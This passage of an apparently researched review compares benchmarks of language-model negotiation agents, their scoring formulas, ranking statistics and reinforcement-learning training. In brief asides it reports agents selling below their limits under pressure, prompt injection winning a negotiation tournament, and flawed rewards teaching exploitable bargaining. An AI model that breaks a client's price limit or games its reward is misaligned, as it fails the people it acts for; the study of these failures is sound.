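The additive rule doesn't work for violations. Nearly all the sellers' losses in no-gains cases came against o3. The table breaks them down by seller, with 200 cases per pairing.

| Seller | Losses when selling to o3 | Losses when selling to the other four buyers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23 of 200 (11.5%) | 0 of 800 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 200 (9.5%) | 0 of 800 |
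| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 of 200 (3.5%) | 0 of 800 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 5 of 800 |
| o3 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 800 |

GPT-4.1 had a perfect record as a seller against every opponent except o3. Testing it only in self-play, or only against a fixed opponent other than o3, would not have revealed this weakness.

DeepSeek-V3 took the smallest share of the surplus as a seller but sold to o3 at a loss only once, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, the second-best seller, did so seven times. This does not fit the explanation Bergemann and colleagues suggest, that o3 pressures weaker sellers into bad deals while stronger ones resist. Getting a good price and refusing a bad one under pressure seem to be separate abilities. A company that wants to know whether its agent will respect a price limit should therefore test it against the most aggressive opponents it can find.

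### Differences between companies

In Liang and Xu's self-play negotiations over supply contracts, buyers took an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Liang and Xu conclude that the company behind a model predicts who gets the surplus more reliably than the model's capability does.

But the Qwen models vary widely, which the averages don't show. A high buyer's share in self-play can also mean that the model buys well, sells badly or both. Separating these explanations requires results from negotiations between the three companies' top models. The table combines those results with the self-play results, and each figure is based on 240 negotiations.

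| Buyer | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini 3 Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.3% | 53.9% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.1% | 61.2% | 91.4% |

The additive rule fits all nine figures to within three points. Qwen3-Max took more from every seller than the other two buyers did, and every buyer did best when Qwen3-Max was selling. Its 91.4% in self-play reflects that it was both the best buyer of the three and by far the weakest seller.

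Liang and Xu interpret these results differently. They call a model's bargaining advantage relational rather than intrinsic, and they rate Gemini 3 Pro as the strongest buyer in negotiations between models from different companies, with an average of 66.7%. But that average includes Gemini's purchases from Qwen3-Max, the easiest seller. Qwen's average of about 60% excludes self-play, so it includes no purchases from an easy seller. Whenever the two buy from the same seller, Qwen does better.

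Swapping the buyer and seller roles changed the buyer's share by 7.3 points for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max, 11.3 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 17.8 for Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. Under the additive rule, this change equals the difference between the two models' combined strengths as buyer and seller. Gemini is therefore the best overall bargainer of the three and GPT-5.2 is second, although Qwen is a better buyer than Gemini.

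The models' written reasoning offers some clues to these differences. Gemini 3 Pro's first offers claimed between 82% and 92% of the surplus. GPT-5.2 reasoned about fair splits and covering its costs, and Qwen3-Max, when selling, tended to add a margin to its cost and wait. The total gain was also smaller when Qwen sold. Before discounting, the two sides captured 91.9% of the possible surplus when Qwen sold to GPT-5.2 and 94.0% when it sold to Gemini, but more than 98% when it bought.

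Between two models from the same company, the more capable one did better in both roles. GPT-5.2 took 52.3% when it bought from GPT-5-mini and gave up only 35.2% when it sold to GPT-5-mini. As the seller, GPT-5.2 held out for 2.46 rounds and earned an average profit of $931, compared with 2.03 rounds and $680 for GPT-5-mini.

### A trader made of formulas

When two language models negotiate, one may get a good result because the other made a mistake. Zhang and colleagues avoid this uncertainty in TERMS-Bench by using a scripted trader, whose formulas combine its hidden limit, urgency and stance with the tested agent's recent offers.

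For any offer within its limit, the trader calculates a score:

- score = 6*f* + *u* − 2(1 − √(*k*/*K*)) + stance adjustment

Here *f* is how much better the offer is than the trader's limit, as a fraction of the permitted price range; *u* is the trader's urgency, from 0 to 1; *k* is the current round; and *K* is the last round. The trader accepts with probability 1/(1 + e^(−score)), so a better price, more urgency and a closer deadline all make it more likely to accept.

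Suppose the scripted trader is selling the camera with a limit of $60 and an urgency of 0.5, and permitted prices run from $0 to $200. In round four of ten, the buyer raises its bid by $10, to $80. Then *f* = 20/200 = 0.1, and the score before the stance adjustment is 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.74 = 0.36. In one common setting of the script, the probability of accepting is 59% for a neutral seller, 68% for a conciliatory one and 46% for an aggressive one. The probabilities differ because a $10 increase counts as holding firm in the formulas, which makes a conciliatory trader more willing to accept and an aggressive one less willing.

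If the trader neither accepts nor leaves, it moves part of the way from its last price towards its limit. With an urgency of 0.5 the basic rate is 26%, so a seller with a limit of $60 would lower its asking price from $100 to $89.60. The formula adjusts this rate for stance, adds some noise and reduces the concession if the tested agent has recently conceded a lot, so an agent that gives in quickly gets less in return. The trader's opening price is a random distance from its limit, so the agent can't simply calculate the limit from it.

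Zhang and colleagues created six styles of trader by changing the settings of these formulas. The tested agent doesn't know which style it faces.

| Style | How the trader sets prices | What its messages reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | Mostly from its hidden traits | Its real stance |
| Taciturn | As Candid | Nothing, always neutral |
| Expressive | Reacts strongly to the agent's recent offers | Its real stance |
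| Strategic | As Expressive | Nothing, always neutral |
| Stochastic | Reacts moderately, with very noisy prices | Its stance, unreliably |
| Adversarial | Punishes both quick concessions and stubbornness, with an 80% chance of an aggressive stance | Constant pressure |

Each style appears in all three situations described earlier, and the tested agent makes the first offer in half of the episodes.

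### How 13 models did against the script

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also tested three simple programs that concede a fixed 1%, 10% or 30% of the remaining distance to their own limit with every offer. The table covers the episodes in which a deal was possible. In the first column of results, a failed negotiation counts as zero. The last column compares the agent with a near-ideal policy they computed from the script's formulas.

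| Agent | Share of surplus | Deal rate | Share in completed deals | Compared with near-ideal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 99.3% | 69.9% | 76.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 68.6% | 95.1% | 72.1% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.0% | 98.2% | 67.2% | 72.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 64.0% | 99.8% | 64.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.9% | 99.7% | 64.1% | 69.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.8% | 97.5% | 63.3% | 69.1% |
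| GPT-5.5 | 60.6% | 99.2% | 61.1% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 60.4% | 98.2% | 61.4% | 67.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 60.1% | 99.1% | 60.6% | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.7% | 97.1% | 61.4% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.1% | 99.4% | 53.5% | 59.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 52.2% | 99.9% | 52.3% | 56.6% |
| *30% program* | 38.7% | 99.9% | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| *10% program* | 29.0% | 94.5% | 30.7% | 33.3% |
| *1% program* | 27.3% | 92.2% | 29.6% | 31.3% |
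| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9% | 52.2% | 36.3% | 22.2% |

Twelve of the 13 models beat all three programs. GPT-4o-mini lost to all of them, mainly because it closed so few deals. Among the other twelve, the deal rate is almost useless as a measure of bargaining skill, since Doubao closed the most deals and took the least surplus. The most stubborn program did worst of the three even in the deals it completed, so refusing to concede is a poor strategy against this trader.

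The four styles at the top of the earlier table also let Zhang and colleagues measure the effect of words alone. Candid and Taciturn traders use the same price formulas, as do Expressive and Strategic ones, so only the messages differ within each pair. All 13 models took less of the surplus when the messages revealed the trader's real stance, even though extra information should help or at worst make no difference. The drop ranged from 0.9 points for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a friendly tone led the models to concede too much and a pressing tone unsettled them. This test would be hard to run with a language model as the opponent, because an instruction to sound friendlier would probably change its offers too.

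Small differences in skill can add up over many deals. In an extension, seven of the models ran a trading business that started with $100 and paid running costs for every period and every round of bargaining. Five finished with $380 to $443 on average. Grok 4.20 averaged $110 and went bankrupt in one of its four sessions, while GPT-4o-mini averaged $21 and went bankrupt in half of its sessions.

### Inferring the other side's traits, or knowing them

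An agent might bargain badly because it misjudges the other side or because it judges correctly and then makes poor offers. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these by repeating the same episodes with different information:

- The agent infers the trader's traits from its prices and messages, as in the main test.
- The agent receives the correct *posterior* in every round, meaning the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the possible traits given the evidence so far.
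- The agent learns the trader's actual limit, urgency and stance.

The researchers then divided the gap between the agent's ordinary result and the near-ideal policy into three parts. The table shows how much of the gap each step closed and how much remained. A negative number in the first column means the extra information made the agent's result worse. Any figure the researchers don't state follows from each row adding up to 100%.

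| Model | Gain from correct probabilities | Further gain from knowing the traits | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

GPT-4o-mini hardly improved even with full information about the trader, so its problem was deciding what to offer. The three stronger models improved greatly when given the trader's traits, but only a little when given just the correct probabilities for those traits. Zhang and colleagues conclude that strong models struggle to make decisions under uncertainty. But the probabilities may instead have been hard to use, because they cover every combination of limit, urgency and stance, while a known limit is a single number an agent can aim for.

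The near-ideal policy must infer the trader's traits, so an agent that already knows them has an advantage over it. Grok 4.20's remaining gap of zero therefore doesn't mean that it used its information perfectly. This advantage also helps to explain how Claude Opus 4.7 could beat the policy. Another reason is that the policy plays less precisely because it treats the trader's limit as a multiple of 50.

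The models didn't learn much about the trader during a negotiation. Every model's beliefs stayed about as inaccurate over the ten rounds or became worse, except those of GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers don't count as a frontier model. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs overall but ranked only ninth by surplus.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found a similar problem when both sides were language models. Two copies of Qwen3-235B-A22B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, such as price, delivery date and warranty. In some runs, one or both agents received a ranked list of what the other side cared about. The researchers ran 100 negotiations for each information condition and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

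When only the seller had the list, the buyer's average utility rose and the seller's fell. The sellers' private reasoning correctly identified the buyers' priorities, but the sellers tended to concede on them without requesting enough in return. Cosentino and colleagues then required agents to write down, before each offer, what they would give and what they would request. This made individual offers look more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. Because both agents were copies of one model, the outcomes alone couldn't show whether the seller had used its information badly or the buyer had bargained well, so the researchers had to study the reasoning and the sequence of offers.

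### Closing sales at poor prices

*PrefBench* (Lei, 2026) uses a scripted buyer to test how well language models set prices. The seller offers a fixed package of options for a Mercedes-Benz E350 and has at most five rounds to sell it. It sees the package's list price, its cost (half of the list price) and a rough profile of the buyer, such as age band, income band and main use for the car. It doesn't see how much the buyer would pay.

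In every round, the program calculates the most the buyer will pay. It adds a base sum, the value of the options to this buyer and the buyer's taste for the car's looks, brand and technology, then subtracts an amount for fatigue and adds some noise. The buyer accepts any price at or below this limit. If the price is higher, the buyer may reject the offer, make a counteroffer or leave, and is more likely to leave the further the price is above the limit.

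Over the same 7,500 episodes, the language models closed more than 99% of their sales and never produced an invalid message. Their profits were much less impressive:

| Seller | Average profit |
|---|---|
| Simple program that gradually lowers its price | $14,774 |
| Best language model | $6,749 |
| Program that acts at random | $6,572 |

A deal rate above 99% is a warning sign here. The buyers differ in what they will pay, so a seller that almost never loses a sale is probably charging most of them too little. When a buyer accepts the first offer, the negotiation doesn't show how much more that buyer would have paid. The gradual program starts with a high price and lowers it, so it can charge more to the buyers who are willing to pay more.

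However, the script may exaggerate the models' weakness. The buyer's formula adds the value of the options to a base sum, so a buyer can be willing to pay well above the list price. A language model that treats the list price as a ceiling, as many real customers would, earns a profit of only half that price. Lei therefore limits the conclusion to this benchmark.

### What a script can't show

With a scripted trader, the experimenter can repeat an episode with one detail changed and attribute any difference in the outcome to the tested agent. A scripted trader also isn't vulnerable to tricks such as prompt injection, which won the most value in Vaccaro and colleagues' tournament of prompts, so an agent can't get a high score by exploiting a weakness in another language model.

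A buyer can exploit a weakness in the scripted seller's formulas. With the default settings of TERMS-Bench, a neutral camera seller with a limit of $60 and an urgency of 0.5 accepts a bid of exactly $60 in round four 44% of the time, although it gains nothing from the sale. Raising the bid to $80 increases this only to 59%. A buyer that knew the limit could bid $60 in all ten rounds and would get the camera more than 99% of the time. This may be one reason knowing the trader's traits was so valuable to the stronger models. A real seller would be less likely to sell for no gain, and one that met the same buyer repeatedly would soon learn to hold out for more.

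Persuasion also has no effect on the script, because its formulas use the tested agent's prices but not its words. Because the trader never breaks its own limit, TERMS-Bench couldn't have detected the pressure that led GPT-4.1 to sell to o3 at a loss.

Zhang and colleagues based the parts of their script on research into human bargaining but didn't fit it to records of real negotiations. They describe their near-ideal policy as ideal only against that script. *LLM Rationalis?* suggests that people can negotiate very differently from the script. People negotiating over a house opened close to the middle of the zone of possible agreement, made sudden large concessions and then held firm, whereas the TERMS-Bench trader opens at a random distance from its limit and usually concedes more steadily. The language models in *LLM Rationalis?*, small ones such as GPT-4.1-mini, didn't behave like people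 either. As buyers, they all opened at the seller's lowest acceptable price. Replacing the script with another language model therefore wouldn't necessarily make the opponent behave more like a person.

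## From payoffs to scores

To rank models, an experimenter has to combine hundreds of prices, limits and failed negotiations into one number per model. Different formulas can put different models first, even when applied to the same negotiations.

### Completed deals or all negotiations

Suppose a tough agent takes 60% of the surplus when it closes a deal, but reaches a deal in only 70% of the negotiations where one is possible. An easy-going agent takes 50% and reaches a deal in 95%. The tough agent scores higher if the experimenter averages only over completed deals. If a failed negotiation counts as zero, the tough agent earns 0.70 × 60% = 42% of the available surplus and the easy-going one earns 0.95 × 50% = 47.5%.

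The top two models in TERMS-Bench swap ranks when the score covers all possible deals instead of only completed ones. GLM-5.1 took 72.1% of the surplus in the deals it completed and Claude Opus 4.6 took 69.9%, but Claude closed more deals and led over all possible deals by 69.4% to 68.6%. Bergemann and colleagues also rank their five models by surplus share times deal rate. The order is the same as for completed deals alone, because their models' deal rates differ much less than their surplus shares.

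An average over completed deals is also subject to a *selection effect*, because it depends on which negotiations an agent completes. Suppose two camera sellers, both with a limit of $60, each negotiate with four buyers whose limits are $70, $80, $90 and $100. The flexible seller settles halfway between its own limit and the buyer's. The firm seller asks $89 and never lowers its price, so it sells only to the two buyers with the highest limits.

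| Seller | Average share, completed deals | Average share, all four buyers | Average gain, all four buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 50.0% | 50.0% | $12.50 |
| Firm | 84.6% | 42.3% | $14.50 |

The firm seller's 84.6% excludes the two buyers it lost. The flexible seller scores higher when those buyers are counted, but the firm seller still earns more money because the lost buyers had the least to spend.

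### Dollars or shares

An average in dollars gives more weight to negotiations with a large surplus, while an average of shares weights them all equally. The choice matters most for a model that bargains better over cheap items than over expensive ones, or the reverse. Suppose the surplus is $8 on a $20 item and $800 on a $2,000 item:

| Agent | Share on the $20 item | Share on the $2,000 item | Average share | Average gain |
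|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good with cheap items | 80% | 40% | 60% | $163.20 |
| Good with expensive items | 20% | 50% | 35% | $200.80 |

When results are averaged in dollars, the expensive item counts as much as 100 cheap ones, so Zhang and colleagues report average dollars only as a secondary measure. A company choosing a purchasing agent might still prefer average dollars if the test items resemble what it buys.

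Shares become unstable when the surplus is small. If the buyer's limit is $100 and the seller's is $99, a buyer that pays $105 has a share of −500%, which cancels out ten deals at 50%. Zhang and colleagues keep such losses in the average at full size. Bergemann and colleagues calculate shares only for deals in which neither side broke its limit, so a reader has to check the violation rate separately.

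Another method is to add up an agent's profits and divide by the largest total it could have earned. Zhang and colleagues do this for 192 scenarios in which the agent buys goods to resell, and call the unearned fraction the *regret rate*. Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592 and missed 29% of the possible profit. The best simple fixed-concession program earned $48,776 and missed 50%, and GPT-4o-mini missed 80%. The weakest agents all had average profit margins of about 26%, although their regret rates differed by tens of percentage points. The regret rate is the same in any currency, but an order for 50 units still usually affects it more than an order for one.

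### AgenticPay's points

Liu and colleagues give each outcome in AgenticPay three scores. For a deal within both limits in round *t*, they are:

- buyer's score = 0.99^(*t*−1) × (30 + 55 × buyer's share + 15)
- seller's score = 0.99^(*t*−1) × (30 + 55 × seller's share + 15)
- global score = 0.99^(*t*−1) × (30 + 55 × 4 × buyer's share × seller's share + 15)

The 30 points are for closing a deal, the 55 for its quality and the 15 for efficiency. But every valid deal earns the full 15 before discounting, however long it takes, so only the 1% discount per round rewards speed. A valid deal therefore earns 45 points before its price and the discount are taken into account. A failed negotiation scores −2.6.

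The scores for a first-round deal are:

| Split of the surplus | Global score | Side with the larger share | Side with the smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 100 | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| 60/40 | 97.8 | 78 | 67 |
| 80/20 | 80.2 | 89 | 56 |
| 100/0 | 45 | 100 | 45 |

All four deals create the same total surplus. The global score falls because it rewards equality, so it doesn't measure how much the two sides gained together.

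The buyer's and seller's scores also favour caution. Suppose the seller can accept an even split of the surplus now or hold out for 80% and risk losing the sale. Holding out earns more surplus on average if the chance of success is above 62.5%. To earn more points on average, the chance must be above about 82%, because failure also loses the 45 points that come with any deal.

These formulas explain why the overall ranking has different leaders for different scores:

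| Model | Global score | Seller's score | Buyer's score | Seller plus buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86.9 | 76.1 | 63.5 | 139.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.2 | 73.3 | 61.1 | 134.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.7 | 81.1 | 58.5 | 139.6 |

Each model plays both sides here, so its seller and buyer scores come from the same deals. In any valid deal, the two scores add up to 145 minus the discount for delay, whatever the price. Claude and GPT-5.2 have the same total, so GPT-5.2's five-point lead as a seller is matched by a five-point deficit as a buyer. The scores correspond to an average seller's share of about 71% of the surplus for GPT-5.2 and about 62% for Claude. The more uneven split raises GPT-5.2's seller score but lowers its global score.

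When the models played each other, GPT-5.2 came fourth of five as a seller, behind even the small Qwen3-14B. Its sellers may have done well in the ranking only because they faced its own weak buyers, so the ranking doesn't show that GPT-5.2 is the best seller.

Gemini's total is about five points lower than the other two, although it closed a deal in every task. Some of the gap comes from taking a round longer on average. Most of it probably comes from the 3 of 111 tasks (2.7%) in which Gemini proposed a price outside the acceptable range. The formula scores a deal outside the limits as a failure, and three such deals would bring Gemini's total to almost exactly 134.4. If this is right, its 100% deal rate includes three deals in which one side lost money.

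Qwen3-14B has a global score of 63.9, compared with 81.7 for GPT-5.2. Nearly all of this gap comes from the 20.7% of tasks that Qwen3-14B failed to close. Without those tasks, its average is about 81. This comparison has its own selection effect, because the tasks Qwen3-14B failed to close may have been the harder ones.

### MERIT: fitting a score to people's preferences

Liu and colleagues chose their weights themselves. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, instead estimated theirs from people's judgements. Their benchmark, AgoraBench, tests buyers in nine market settings, including ones with a monopoly seller or payment by instalments. MERIT, their score for the buyer, has three components:

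- *Consumer surplus* is the buyer's share of the surplus, (buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − seller's cost).
- *Negotiation power* is how far the price fell from the seller's opening price, (opening price − price) / (opening price − seller's cost).
- *Acquisition ratio* is how similar the purchased item is to the one the buyer wanted. A program converts both descriptions into lists of numbers and compares them, and the wanted item itself scores 1.

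The buyer's score is 1.0139 × consumer surplus + 0.8812 × negotiation power + 1.1049 × acquisition ratio, with a maximum of 3. If the camera seller opens at $120 and settles at $85, the components are 0.375, 0.583 and 1 respectively, so the score is 2.00.

To find the weights, Oh and colleagues recruited 180 people through Mechanical Turk, 20 for each of nine products. Each person read 20 pairs of negotiations and chose the one that was better for the buyer. In half of the pairs, both buyers got the item they wanted. In the other half, the purchased items differed. The researchers then fitted a *Bradley-Terry model*, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one negotiation to the other:

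probability of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

MERIT's weights are the ones that made the participants' answers most likely, rescaled to add up to 3. MERIT predicted the answers better than profit did, with an AUC of 0.80 against 0.68. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

MERIT improves on profit mainly when the buyer could end up with the wrong item. In one of AgoraBench's scenarios, a buyer with $550 wants a DSLR camera, which cost the seller $500 and has an asking price of $750. The seller also has a film camera that cost $250 and has an asking price of $400. If the buyer gets the DSLR for $530, its profit is $20 and its MERIT score is 2.29. If it gets the film camera for $300, its profit rises to $250 but its score falls to 2.07. The film camera gives a higher profit only because the calculation uses the $550 budget as the value of either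 camera.

MERIT and profit always rank two buyers the same way when both purchase the same item from the same starting position, because consumer surplus and negotiation power both fall as the price rises. The rankings can still differ when one buyer often fails to close a deal. The table shows results for single products with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the seller, counting each failed negotiation as zero in both averages.

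| Buyer | Method | Deal rate | Average profit | MERIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Reasons before each move | 99.6% | $22.50 | 1.849 |
| GPT-5.1 | Raises its offer on a fixed schedule | 50.4% | $25.10 | 1.423 |
| GPT-5.1 | Has the MERIT formula in its prompt | 99.1% | $30.70 | 2.027 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Reasons before each move | 99.8% | $6.10 | 1.457 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Raises its offer on a fixed schedule | 67.1% | $40.60 | 1.856 |
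| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Has the MERIT formula in its prompt | 99.8% | $19.60 | 1.778 |

With GPT-5.1, the fixed schedule earned more than ordinary reasoning despite losing half of the sales, yet it ranked well below ordinary reasoning on MERIT. Oh and colleagues write that profit and the other raw results support their main findings, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an exception. With that model, the fixed schedule beat the prompt with the MERIT formula on both measures and earned about twice the profit.

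MERIT penalises failure heavily because buying the wanted item earns 1.10 points whatever the price. If the camera buyer pays its full $100 limit after an opening price of $120, it scores 1.40 out of 3, while a buyer that walks away scores 0. This gap is hard to justify, because a buyer's limit is by definition the price at which buying is no better than walking away. Survey participants compared one purchase with another, so the survey couldn't measure how much worse they consider buying nothing. Oh and colleagues chose the score of 0 for that outcome themselves.

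Negotiation power also gives the buyer credit for a high opening price, which the seller chooses. If the camera seller opens at $180 instead of $120, the same $85 price scores 2.18 instead of 2.00. Some credit is reasonable, since a high opening price makes the buyer's task harder. When Oh and colleagues raised a camera's opening price from $520 to $550, three older Gemini models paid $5 to $15 more on average. Their MERIT scores also fell, so the credit didn't fully offset the higher prices.

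### What counts as a good result

A share of 37.5%, which the camera buyer gets at $85, is hard to interpret without a reference point. The most common one is the even split, which John Nash derived in 1950 from a set of conditions that a fair bargain should meet. Nash's solution is the price that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. For the camera, this product is (100 − *p*) × (*p* − 60), which is largest at $80. AgenticPay's quality term is the same product, rescaled so that an even split gives 1.

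Nash's solution gives an even split only if the two sides have equal fallbacks and the same attitude to money. It also depends on both sides' limits, and an agent normally doesn't know both. Someone who hires a buyer's agent usually wants a low price, so an agent that aims for an even split may be working against its client.

An equilibrium accounts for the agents' bargaining positions, but it assumes that both reason perfectly and expect each other to. With discount factors of 0.4 for the buyer and 0.9 for the seller, Rubinstein's model gives the buyer between 6% and 16% of the surplus, so 37.5% would be an excellent result for the buyer.

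Using the best response to a known opponent as the benchmark doesn't require the opponent to be rational, but the experimenter must know exactly how it behaves. If the camera seller's script would have accepted $65, the buyer could have had 87.5% of the surplus, so a 37.5% share is poor. In TERMS-Bench, the near-ideal policy takes roughly 90%. Claude Opus 4.6's 69.4% is well above an even split but only about three-quarters of what was possible against that script.

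Some experiments also score models relative to the others tested. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models run simulated online shops for a year, including negotiating with suppliers. Its profile of the leading models rescales each measure so that the best of the 18 scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Bergemann and colleagues rescale their performance profiles in the same way. This can make trivial differences look large. The five models Bergemann and colleagues tested almost never broke their limits when a deal was possible, and the researchers say the small differences between them could be chance. The rescaled profile still gives one model the top score for respecting its limit and another zero.

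A high negotiation score doesn't guarantee a profitable business, either. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best bargainer in Fan and colleagues' simulation but only average on profit. GPT-5.6 Sol made the most money, turning 100,000 yuan into about 1.43 million.

### How many negotiations a ranking needs

Liu and colleagues ran each task once per model at temperature 0, which makes a model always choose its most likely next word. Running a task again should therefore produce much the same conversation, but a slightly different product or price might have led to a different result.

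Claude's lead of nearly five points in the global ranking is fairly large, but the order of the next two models could easily change. Gemini 3 Flash beat GPT-5.2 by 82.2 to 81.7 over all 111 tasks, but one more failed deal would have lowered Gemini's score by about 0.8 points and put it behind. On the 80 tasks with realistic business scenarios, GPT-5.2 led by 85.3 to 83.1.

Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a *95% confidence interval*, a range calculated by a method that captures the true average in about 95% of samples. Zhang and colleagues report intervals of ±1.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and ±1.6 for GLM-5.1 over 1,200 possible deals. Since Claude led by only 0.8 points, the order of the two is uncertain. AgenticPay has 13 tasks with one buyer, one seller and one product. If the shares in those tasks vary as much as Claude's do in TERMS-Bench, their average would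 have an interval of about ±13 points.

Experimenters can repeat each negotiation to average out the randomness in a model's replies, but repetition can't make up for having too few situations. With *m* different situations and *k* repeats of each, the standard error of the average is:

√(*B*/*m* + *W*/(*mk*))

Here *B* is the variance between situations and *W* is the variance between repeats of the same situation. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the average. Suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of 20 points between situations and 10 points between repeats:

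| Design | Conversations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 13 situations, once each | 13 | 6.2 points |
| 13 situations, ten times each | 130 | 5.6 points |
| 130 situations, once each | 130 | 2.0 points |

Ten times as many conversations hardly help if they all use the same 13 situations.

Oh and colleagues ran ten negotiations per product in each market setting, averaged the results for each product, and then averaged across products. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) also repeated each situation ten times, so its 2,250 conversations with a language model as the broker cover only 225 different situations. Programs that follow fixed rules are much cheaper to test, and the same study ran 21,000 negotiations for each of them, enough to measure the deal rate to within 0.7 percentage points.

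Zhang et al. and Bergemann et al. both gave every model the same situations, which makes more precise comparisons possible. The experimenter can subtract one model's result from another's in each situation and calculate an interval for the average difference. If a narrow zone of agreement makes an episode difficult for both models, much of that difficulty cancels out in the subtraction. Separate intervals for each model, such as those for Claude and GLM-5.1, don't remove this shared difficulty.

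When agents negotiate repeatedly and remember earlier deals, results within a run are not independent, so a hundred deals from one run may contain much less information than a hundred from separate runs. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a study of repeated negotiations among several agents, therefore calculates each measure separately for every run and bases its intervals on the variation between runs. It also compares conditions by pairing runs that share a random seed, the number that determines a simulation's random draws.

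## Using the utility function as a training reward

An experimenter can use the utilities from simulated negotiations as a reward to train a model, rather than averaging them to rank models. Training adjusts the model so that it bargains more as it did in its higher-scoring runs. If the scoring formula is flawed, the model can learn to bargain in ways the formula wrongly rewards.

### From a score to a lesson

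In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt with a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely. In a negotiation, the reward can be the agent's share of the surplus or its profit. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) uses profit to train a seller that faces several buyers.

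A single reward is a poor measure of how well an agent bargained, because it also depends on the opponent and the limits. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) therefore compares rewards only within a group of negotiations over the same product with the same limits. Each negotiation's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

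Suppose the camera buyer negotiates four times, with limits of $100 and $60, and the reward is its share of the surplus:

| Run | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Buys at $70 | 0.75 | +1.53 |
| Buys at $85 | 0.375 | +0.22 |
| Buys at $95 | 0.125 | −0.65 |
| No deal | 0 | −1.09 |

The algorithm makes the buyer's words and offers in the first two runs more likely and those in the other two less likely. Every word in a run gets the same credit, so a pointless remark in the $70 run becomes more likely along with the low opening bid. If all four runs get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

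### Imitation first, then reinforcement

Bergemann and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, in two stages. They first had a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, negotiate with itself, filtered the conversations and trained the Qwen models to reproduce its turns. They then trained the Qwen models with GRPO, using eight runs for each pair of limits. In this stage the models negotiated against GPT-4.1, sometimes as buyer and sometimes as seller.

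After each stage, the researchers tested the models against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which had not been an opponent in training. The table shows some of the largest effects.

| Result | Opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer's surplus share | GPT-4.1 | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| 8B buyer's surplus share | o3-mini | 11.2% | 36.1% | 11.6% |
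| 14B seller's deal rate | GPT-4.1 | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| 14B seller's deal rate | o3-mini | 94.5% | 41.0% | 95.5% |
| 8B seller's losing deals, no-gains cases | GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| 8B seller's losing deals, no-gains cases | o3-mini | 4.0% | 0.25% | 6.5% |

Imitation roughly doubled the surplus share in most pairings and usually lowered the deal rate. Reinforcement learning then reversed both changes, and on most measures the models ended within two percentage points of where they had started.

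Whether imitation helped overall depends on the model and role. The untrained 14B seller took 39.4% of the surplus in its deals with GPT-4.1, or about 38% of all available surplus when failed negotiations count as zero. After imitation, its share of all available surplus was at most about 34%, because it lost half of its sales and the imitation-trained sellers averaged no more than 68% of the surplus in any price group. The 8B buyer made more deals after imitation and took a larger share of the surplus in them. Its deal rate against GPT-4.1 rose from 53.5% to 69.8%, and its share of all available surplus rose from about 12% to 28%.

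The imitation-trained buyers also did much better on cheap items. When the 8B buyer's limit was in the lowest fifth, its share against o3-mini rose from 1.8% to 31.5%. This suggests it had learned to scale its offers to an item's value, since it had never bargained with o3-mini. Reinforcement learning undid this improvement too.

### What the reward could not tell apart

The reward in the second stage had four parts, for a maximum of 2.5 points:

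- up to 0.5 for messages that contain a readable command
- up to 0.5 for commands that run without an error
- up to 0.5 for consistency, with deductions for accepting a worse deal than one the agent had rejected, or proposing terms worse than those the other side had already turned down
- up to 1 for the agent's surplus share

The last part is zero both when there is no deal and when the agent accepts a loss. For the camera buyer, this gives:

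| Limits | Outcome | Points for surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer $100, seller $60 | Buys at $85 | 0.375 |
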